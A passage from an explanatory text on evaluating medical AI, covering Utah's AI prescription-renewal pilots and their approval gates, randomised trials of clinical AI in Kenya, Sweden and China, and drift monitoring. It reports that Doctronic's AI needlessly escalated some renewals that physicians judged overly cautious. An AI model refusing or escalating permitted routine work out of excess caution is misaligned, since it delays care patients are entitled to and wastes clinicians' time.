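At least one physician endorses 97 of the recommendations, but both endorse only 85. The agreement rate is therefore 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on how the company counts the same opinions. The counting rule also matters for Nolla, because the state wants two physicians to approve each of its early prescriptions. Whoever sets a gate should specify both the number and the counting rule, and send a random sample of endorsed recommendations to a second reviewer.

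In this invented table, the physicians agree with each other 88% of the time, slightly less often than either agrees with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports a similar early result, with reviewers agreeing with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but the AI's errors could still be more harmful than the physicians' differences of opinion. The state's analysis found that the risk from disagreements was generally mild, but it could cover only those that a reviewer had raised.

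### Overcautious escalations

Doctronic's AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of its escalations for clinical reasons and called the other 31% overly cautious. If those rates held for all 28%, then out of every 100 requests the AI recommended renewal for 72, rightly escalated 19 and needlessly escalated nine.

Counting both kinds of decision lowers the overall agreement rate to about 85%, or 89% with the more generous figure for approvals. A single rate is not very informative, because a needless escalation wastes time while a wrongful approval can injure someone. Doctronic has to report the two kinds of disagreement to the state separately, which is sensible.

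Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more medications in response. This could save patients some trouble, because a looser AI would approve some of the nine cases that it had needlessly escalated, but it might also approve some of the 19 that it had rightly escalated. The gate's 250 reviews would then cover an earlier version of the system. The company could run the new version on the stored cases to see which decisions change, and have physicians review those. If many decisions change, the count of reviews should start again.

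### How much a clean run proves

A gate often requires that no serious error occur in a set number of cases. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

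Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A clean run of 250 cases cannot rule out 120 errors, though it does not make them likely. To be confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 clean cases, more than twice the number that Doctronic's agreement covers with full review.

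The bound also holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 70%, a clean record of 250 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 1.7%. If they catch 50%, the bound doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%.

An overall count can also hide a lack of evidence about the most dangerous drugs. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners such as apixaban, along with vitamins and allergy tablets. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, the first 250 would include about five of them. Even if all five were handled without error, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%.

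The state has since improved Doctronic's terms. Each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group. Axios had described a similar limit in January, so Doctronic may already have planned to do this. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could move on.

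However, the new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the signed agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, said that many people came back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If a woman renews three heart medicines and the AI misses the same kidney problem each time, the record has three entries that all come from one patient. A gate could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of different patients in each group.

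Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops has a similar weakness, because it is informative only if enough of the patients who apply should trigger a hard stop. If ten such patients applied and the AI stopped all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Testers can get far more evidence, without waiting for real cases, by submitting hundreds of applications from invented patients who are pregnant or too young.

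### What a 98% pass mark can detect

Agreement rates are uncertain too. If physicians endorse 245 of 250 decisions, the observed rate is 98%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. At 95%, physicians would disagree with the AI two and a half times as often as the observed rate suggests.

Legion's mark is *above* 98%, so 245 endorsements would fail and 246 would pass. The table gives the chance that an AI passes this gate at different true agreement rates, assuming the cases are independent.

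| True agreement rate | Chance of at least 246 endorsements in 250 |
|---|---|
| 96% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% |
| 98% | 44% |
| 99% | 89% |

The gate is fairly good at stopping an AI with a true rate of 96%, but it lets through about one in eight with a true rate of 97%. Legion's second gate is stricter, because it allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. An AI with a true rate of 98% would pass it less than 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would pass only about 46% of the time. Legion therefore needs a system that is well above the pass mark.

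A gate with only 100 cases is much worse at telling a stronger AI from a weaker one. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. With a pass mark of 95% agreement in 100 cases, an AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time.

A regulator could instead require the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed the pass mark. With a pass mark of 95%, a company would need about 245 endorsements in 250, compared with 238 if only the observed rate counted. This protects patients from systems that pass by luck, but good systems would also fail more often or need longer trials. The extra delay is probably worthwhile for a blood thinner but may not be for an acne cream.

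Repeated attempts weaken any of these gates. An AI with a true rate of 97% has a 13% chance of passing Legion's first gate in one attempt, but a 34% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. A company that fails should therefore have to show what it has changed before it tries again.

### Agreement and correctness

All these calculations treat the physician's verdict as the truth, but the AI and the physician can both be wrong.

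Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases, and two reviewers each wrongly override 2% of its correct decisions. The careful reviewer catches 90% of the AI's errors, while the careless one catches 30%. The careful reviewer then agrees with about 94% of the AI's decisions, and the careless one with about 97%. If the pass mark is 95% agreement, the AI passes only under the careless reviewer.

This is awkward for a company that employs its own reviewers, as Doctronic does. The agreement rate can rise without anyone acting in bad faith. Reviewers who get used to seeing sound recommendations may read them faster, which would make the AI appear to improve even if its decisions stayed the same.

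Reviewers also judged Doctronic's renewals using the information the AI had gathered. If that information didn't include a new medicine the patient had started elsewhere, both physicians could endorse a dangerous renewal, and it would be recorded as a success.

Conversely, some disagreements are the physician's mistake. A reviewer who questions a sound renewal lowers the AI's score. Differences in habit can also lower it, for example over how recently a patient on blood-pressure tablets should have had a blood test.

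A better gate would combine the agreement rate with evidence that does not depend on the company's reviewers. Planted errors would show how many mistakes those reviewers catch. Outside physicians could judge a sample of cases from the full medical record, without seeing the AI's decision. Someone could later check whether patients had side effects or were hospitalized. The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data and requires outside auditors to examine decision logs and stress-test the guardrails in pilots such as Nolla's. These steps are useful, but auditors cannot find facts in the logs that the AI never collected.

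### The medical board's call for suspension

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

They objected on clinical grounds that a renewal is a medical decision, in which a physician should reconsider the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also feared that financial motives had overridden patient safety.

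The state refused a day later, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks the questions the board considered essential, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. The state said it had no financial interest in the outcome and could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks.

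The reply reasonably answers the demand for immediate suspension, provided the physicians' review is effective. It is much less helpful on what should happen later, because its main argument no longer applies once the AI can send renewals to pharmacies without prior approval. The promise to act on missed benchmarks is also weaker than it sounds, because the agreement gives no numbers.

In its clinical argument, the board compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at every renewal, but ordinary practice often falls short of that. Doctronic pointed out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. An AI that asks about side effects every time could be safer than a clinician who signs in a hurry, but it could also be worse than a physician who knows the patient and remembers why she prescribed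 the drug. The agreement includes no comparison group, so the pilot cannot show which is closer to the truth.

The board had a stronger case about the process. The state did not dispute leaving the board out before launch, and said it looked forward to involving the board more. The board has since set up an AI working group that reviews proposals and meets regularly with the Utah Office of AI Policy. The Office says new proposals will also go to outside evaluators.

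### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in its first phase in August 2026, seven months after launch, perhaps partly because of the new rule of 250 prescriptions per medication group. The state has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache remedy containing butalbital.

After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the status report in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the guardrails greatly limited the risk to typical users. Physicians were approving every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents does not show how safe the AI would be by itself.

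Doctronic's original 12-month term ran to October 2026, and the Office says any continuation requires a new decision. The state's fact sheet gives pass marks for Legion but no results. Nolla's pilot has begun and is due to end on 5 October 2027. August AI's pilot, which will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness's, which will plan pelvic-floor therapy, had not started by early October. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) described the expansion as a test of whether AI can widen access without replacing human medical judgement. The state had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when it presented its slides to the medical board.

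The slow progress also delays measurements of benefit, because the Office postponed most of them until the later phases, when it would have better evidence of safety. Its three-month report had only anecdotes of benefit, such as praise for the chatbot's round-the-clock service and its ability to speak several languages. If a pilot's term ends during the first phase, the state will know how often physicians agreed with the AI but not whether patients took their medicines more reliably or stayed healthier.

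## What trials in live care have found

Utah's prescription pilots have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether patients do better with the AI than without it. A randomised trial can show this because chance alone decides who gets the AI. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in most other ways, so any difference in the patients' health probably comes from the AI and how clinicians responded to it.

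Trials in live care are still rare for LLMs. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a 2026 trial in Kenya as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. An earlier study of the same tool had found fewer clinical errors, so the Kenyan trial is a good test of whether fewer errors lead to healthier patients.

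### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

Drug trials usually randomise each patient individually. This works badly for software that advises clinicians, because a clinician who learns something from the AI will also apply that knowledge to patients in the group without AI. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this problem by randomising whole groups of patients, such as everyone a particular clinician sees. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials of LLMs that randomise by clinician or by institution.

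The drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The design effect measures how many more patients the trial needs as a result. With $m$ patients per clinician and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The Kenyan trial was designed for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. Even with a correlation that small, 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 assigned individually.

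### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its record system. Clinicians had to click a button to get its advice.

Penda audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 later visits and considered 7.8% of the outputs potentially harmful. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases would almost certainly have found some, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards.

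Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This could be automation bias, but some clinicians who seemed to follow harmful advice may have been keeping to their own plan. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the AI had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit without being asked:

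1. The clinician fills in part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another field.
2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, along with Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad entries.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues.
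5. She makes the decision. If she changes the record, the check runs again.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how the tool helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

### Getting clinicians to use the alerts

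*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work it took to make the alerts usable. In early tests, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Red alerts about incomplete histories appeared so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. The developers added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would come. The tool became slow when many clinicians used it at once, so engineers had to rework it to respond in under three seconds on average.

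From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the AI ran without showing alerts, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group were "left in red", meaning that the AI's last check had still found a serious problem.

At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, praised clinicians who used the tool well, and told each one how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those without them.

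A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or, sometimes, just by adding a sentence to the notes. The colours did reflect quality to some extent, as independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis and 21% of those that ended with green. Still, a clinic that rewards staff for clearing alerts may get better notes without an equal improvement in care.

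### Fewer errors in the notes

The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because someone transposed two digits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows results for the period after coaching began. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and numbers needed to treat.

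| | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 7% to 18% |

In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the AI, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Coaching probably explains part of the later improvement, but Penda was also fixing the tool's speed and thresholds during that first month.

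Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.29 out of 1. Inconsistent ratings by people who don't know which group a visit was in tend to hide a difference rather than create one. A more serious weakness is that the physicians saw only the records. Clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and a visit can look better because the clinician wrote more down. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

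The alerts also lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without the AI to 16.4 with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could also be due to chance.

### The trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended and ran until 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients.

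Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians independently judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, and for a rare event it is close to the ratio of the two risks. The results are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The paper's abstract states that the AI "did not reduce treatment failure", but it would be more accurate to call the result inconclusive.

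Two features of the trial may have made the AI look less useful than in the earlier study. The researchers added no incentives to use it. Also, if they assigned clinicians to groups again, some in the control group had just spent 11 weeks using the tool and may have kept habits they learned from it.

### How adjustment reversed the result

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ones favour the AI. This can happen when the groups contain different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

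| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic corrects this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

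The adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one, and it came from the trial's main analysis rather than a later search for a better result. But it depends on a statistical model based on data with only 196 failures, an average of about 12 per clinic. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but these are not independent confirmations because the model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

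### Thirty-three serious events

During the trial there were 27 hospitalisations and six deaths. Reviewers concluded that the AI had caused none of them and found no "safety signal" (a pattern that suggests harm).

This is reassuring but does not show that care with the AI was equally safe. Among the patients in the analysis, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out that the AI nearly doubled the odds. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

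Reviewers can also notice some harms more easily than others. If a clinician prescribes a dangerous drug that the AI suggested, the suggestion is in the record, but it is much harder to connect a missed pneumonia to a green tick that reassured her.

A death in the 2025 study shows how hard it can be to assign a cause. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician in the AI group. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers reasonably concluded that the AI's advice had not caused the death, but for a hospital, an alert that fails to appear is as much a system fault as bad advice.

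### Good advice that clinicians could ignore

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

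Refusals cannot account for most of the unjustified responses. Even if every refusal and every case of full compliance was unjustified, at least 289 of the 573 partial responses must have been as well. Clinicians often did something about the alert but not enough. A hypothetical example is recording a low oxygen level without sending the child to hospital.

Some of these responses may have been more sensible than they looked, because the reviewers judged them from records, while the clinician could see the patient and knew which drugs the clinic had in stock. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

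Even allowing for that, the advice was good much more often than clinicians fully followed it. A more accurate model could fix at most the few bad alerts and would do little about the good ones that clinicians ignored. Penda could make red alerts binding, but clinicians would then have to do something questionable in response to about 42 in every 1,000. Requiring a short reason for each refusal would be safer, and the reasons would show which alerts were wrong. Of these remedies, only the coaching in 2025 has evidence to support it, so a clinic that buys the software without planning for coaching can expect less benefit from it.

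### The MASAI mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI that changed how breast cancer screening worked, rather than only giving advice. Software gave every scan in the AI group a risk score, which decided how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read each low-risk scan, and the usual two read each high-risk scan, with suspicious areas marked. Radiologists could ignore the marks. Using the AI cut their reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

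*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 randomly assigned women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so a method that saved work but missed dangerous cancers would probably lead to more interval cancers.

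| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly met the criterion. News reports such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) said that it reduced interval cancers by 12%. That is the best estimate, but the trial did not establish any reduction because the confidence interval includes 1.

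Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness. Finding such cancers raises sensitivity whether or not it helps the women. Even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. The trial covered only one screening round (AJMC, 2026), and a second would show whether the AI had mostly found cancers earlier.

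The main-outcome estimates in the Swedish (MASAI) and Kenyan (AI Consult) trials both favour the AI, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect. MASAI still counts as a success because its AI saved a great deal of work and so only had to be about as good as the usual method. AI Consult needed to show a benefit because it took up clinicians' attention.

### A chatbot before the specialist

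In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. PreA took a patient's history before a specialist visit and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. One group of patients used it alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it.

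Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who used the PreA chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. After allowing for the time spent reading reports, specialists saved about a minute per patient. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up. They rated ease of communication with the specialist 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among patients who did not use PreA.

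Specialists rated how much the report helped coordinate care at 3.69 out of 5 with PreA and 1.73 without it. But the report without PreA contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any useful history would have scored higher.

The researchers could not distinguish the specialists' notes on patients who had used PreA from their notes on patients who had not. They take this as evidence that the specialists were not copying the AI, but it could equally mean that the AI's reports rarely changed a decision. The trial mainly measured time and opinions, so it shows that the chatbot made a crowded clinic faster and more pleasant, but not whether patients got the right treatment or recovered sooner.

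### From fewer errors to healthier patients

Consultation time and rated errors are process measures, which describe the care patients receive rather than what happens to their health. They change soon after a new tool is introduced, and it is fairly easy to tell whether the tool caused the change. Deaths and hospitalisations matter more, but they are rare and have many causes. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* describes the choice between the two kinds of measure as a trade-off.

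The Kenyan trial used both kinds of measure. In a review of 2,000 visits, physicians rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans higher, which supports the 2025 result. But several specific actions did not clearly improve, including correct antibiotic use, the diagnosis of high blood pressure and the referral of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they add to the suspicion that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care.

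Another, simpler explanation for why patients did not clearly benefit is that many recover whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the AI, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial's control group had a treatment failure. Most of those errors evidently did no harm that appeared within two weeks.

If treatment errors caused every failure, and the AI prevented the same share of failures as of errors, 13%, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%, so it would probably have missed an effect this small. Detecting it would take about 135,000 patients, with the same allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take 139,000.

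Some patient-reported measures are easier to collect but can mislead. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought further care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. A trial that counted visits elsewhere as failures could therefore penalise an AI for preventing unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

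A more practical design would enrol patients who are more likely to get worse, such as infants with a high fever. If 10% of them had a treatment failure without the AI, a trial could detect the same 13% reduction with about 25,000 patients. The trial would still be large, and its result might not apply to adults with a cough, but it would test the AI on the patients for whom a missed warning matters most.

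## Monitoring, updating and switching off

The Kenyan trial tested one version of AI Consult at 16 clinics for about three months. A clinic that still uses the tool two years later may have different patients and staff, and the tool may run on a different model with the same interface. Such drift can make the trial's results a poor guide to the tool's current performance, and it is hard to notice because the outputs usually still look normal.

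### Causes of drift

A model can become less reliable even if nobody modifies it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the usual causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems.

An alarm can become less useful simply because the disease becomes less common. If the share of patients who have it falls from 2% to 1%, the positive predictive value of an alarm with 90% sensitivity and specificity falls from 16% to 8%, so nurses answer almost twice as many alarms for each real case.

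Coding changes can do more damage. Suppose a model recognises diabetes by a particular code. If the hospital adopts a new coding system and nobody updates the model, it will treat newly coded diabetic patients as if they did not have the disease.

Changes in staff habits can also make a model less accurate. A sepsis model may learn to link lactate test orders with higher risk, because clinicians order the test when they are worried about a patient. If the emergency department starts ordering it for everyone with a fever, the model will raise more false alarms.

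The most abrupt change comes from a vendor that replaces the LLM inside a product without changing the product's name or appearance.

Some fluctuation in performance is harmless. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 when researchers split the period into quarters. The model may have drifted, or the quarters may have contained too few patients for a steady estimate, and a hospital needs a rule for distinguishing the two.

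### The monitoring loop

Monitoring works as a loop, and the hospital should settle the first three steps before launch:

1. **Choose measures** that would change if the system became unsafe.
2. **Set a baseline** from the silent trial or from the first closely supervised weeks.
3. **Set an alarm limit** for each measure, and name the person who must respond.
4. **Investigate** when a measure crosses its limit. It makes sense to check the data feed and the software version first, because those checks are quick, and then look for changes in patients or staff.
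5. **Correct, restrict or withdraw** the system. Restricting it might mean excluding one ward, or having clinicians approve every output again.

No single measure is enough, since the fast ones are indirect and the direct ones are slow.

| Measure | When the hospital has it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Same day | A broken data feed or new codes | Errors made on good data |
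| Share of patients flagged | Same day | A change in patients or software | Whether the flags are right |
| Override rate | Same week | Outputs that clinicians reject | Errors that clinicians accept |
| Confirmed diagnoses | Days to years | How often the AI is wrong | Patients treated elsewhere, and events that treatment prevented |

Tracking the share of kidneys flagged would have exposed the kidney model's file-format fault within days, because the model flagged every one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds organisational measures, such as whether staff use the system for unintended purposes.

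How much monitoring a tool needs can depend on its risk. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) suggests that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and an occasional review may be enough for low-risk tools.

### A control chart for overrides

A control chart plots a measure week by week between two limits, which mark how far chance alone would normally move it. Suppose clinicians override 10% of an AI's outputs and see 400 outputs a week. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

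$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} = 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. Three standard errors either side of 10% gives limits of 5.5% and 14.5%, or 22 and 58 overrides a week. If nothing has changed, the rate will cross a limit less than once in seven years.

A chart with so few false alarms is slow to detect real changes. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewers catch 70% of the errors and wrongly override about 7% of the correct outputs, which produces the 10% baseline. If the AI's error rate doubles, the override rate rises only to about 13%, and the chart has roughly a one in five chance of detecting the change in any given week. Meanwhile, reviewers miss 12 errors a week instead of six. Limits of two standard errors (7% and 13%) would detect the change about half the time each week, but would produce about two false alarms a year.

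A serious decline can also fail to show on the chart at all. If the AI's error rate doubles while tired reviewers catch only half the share of errors they did before, the override rate stays at about 10%, even though 26 errors a week now get through. Planting errors for reviewers to find would reveal the drop in the share they catch.

An override rate below the lower limit deserves as much attention as one above the upper limit, because either the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading its output.

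A hospital group also needs a separate chart for each site. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it deteriorates at one hospital or in one group of patients. If one clinic produces 40 of the 400 weekly outputs and its override rate triples to 30%, the overall rate rises only to 12%, well inside the limits. The clinic's own chart, with an upper limit of about 24%, would probably show the change in the first week. It would probably not show a rise to 20%, because 40 outputs are too few to detect a change that small.

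### Late, missing and prevented outcomes

An override is a clinician's opinion, but the patient's outcome is a better test of the AI. Some outcomes are slow to appear, and a missed breast cancer may take years. The hospital never learns of others, such as when a patient goes home because of a reassuring AI result and later visits a different emergency department.

A more awkward problem arises when the AI works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents half of those 80 deteriorations.

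| | If nobody acted on the flags | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model appears to have got much worse, although it has not changed and has helped 40 people. A more effective treatment would make it look even worse. If developers retrained the model on these records, it would learn that such patients are at fairly low risk and might stop flagging them.

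Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Live alerts may have had this effect in the four-site study of Epic's second sepsis model.

Recording what staff did after each alert helps, but the patients they chose not to treat were probably less sick than those they treated. Randomly hiding the alerts from some clinicians, as Penda did while it introduced AI Consult, gives a cleaner comparison. Hiding them becomes hard to justify once a hospital has good evidence that the alerts save lives.

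### Checking radiology AI without a diagnosis

Fang and colleagues at Stanford developed a way to judge each output immediately, which they call the Ensemble Monitoring Model. They tested it on AI that looks for bleeding in the brain:

1. The hospital's main AI reads a CT scan and reports a bleed or no bleed.
2. Five other models, with different designs but trained for the same task, read the same scan.
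3. The monitor calculates how many of the five agree with the main AI, from 0% to 100%.
4. Preset thresholds turn the result into increased, similar or decreased confidence in the main AI's output.
5. The radiologist proceeds, looks again or asks for a second opinion.

The monitor needs only the main AI's output, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

The test covered more than 2,900 scans and two detectors, one of them a commercial product with FDA clearance. According to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, the monitor raised confidence in the AI's output in more than half of the cases. It worked best when the AI reported a bleed. On those scans, warnings improved accuracy by up to 38% in relative terms (enough to raise 60% accuracy to about 83%), with false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases.

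Warnings about scans that the AI called clear were less useful. They had a net benefit at the rate of bleeding typical of emergency departments, but at the lower rates among inpatients and outpatients, the extra checking outweighed the benefit. For example, if an AI clears 1,000 outpatient scans and misses two bleeds, a monitor that flags 5% of the clear results would prompt about 50 rechecks, which would find at most two bleeds.

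Stanford Medicine also reports that the monitor missed a wrong output in 4% of cases. If that means 4% of all scans, it may be a large share of the errors. For example, if the detector is wrong on 10% of scans, the monitor would miss 40% of the detector's errors. The missed errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding, which radiologists also find hard. Performance also differed by sex, age and race, so the monitor needs its own local validation.

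Tracking the average agreement between the main AI and the other five from week to week might reveal drift, such as the effect of a new scanner, long before confirmed diagnoses are available. This seems promising, although a new scanner could lead all six to make the same errors, and agreement would then stay high.

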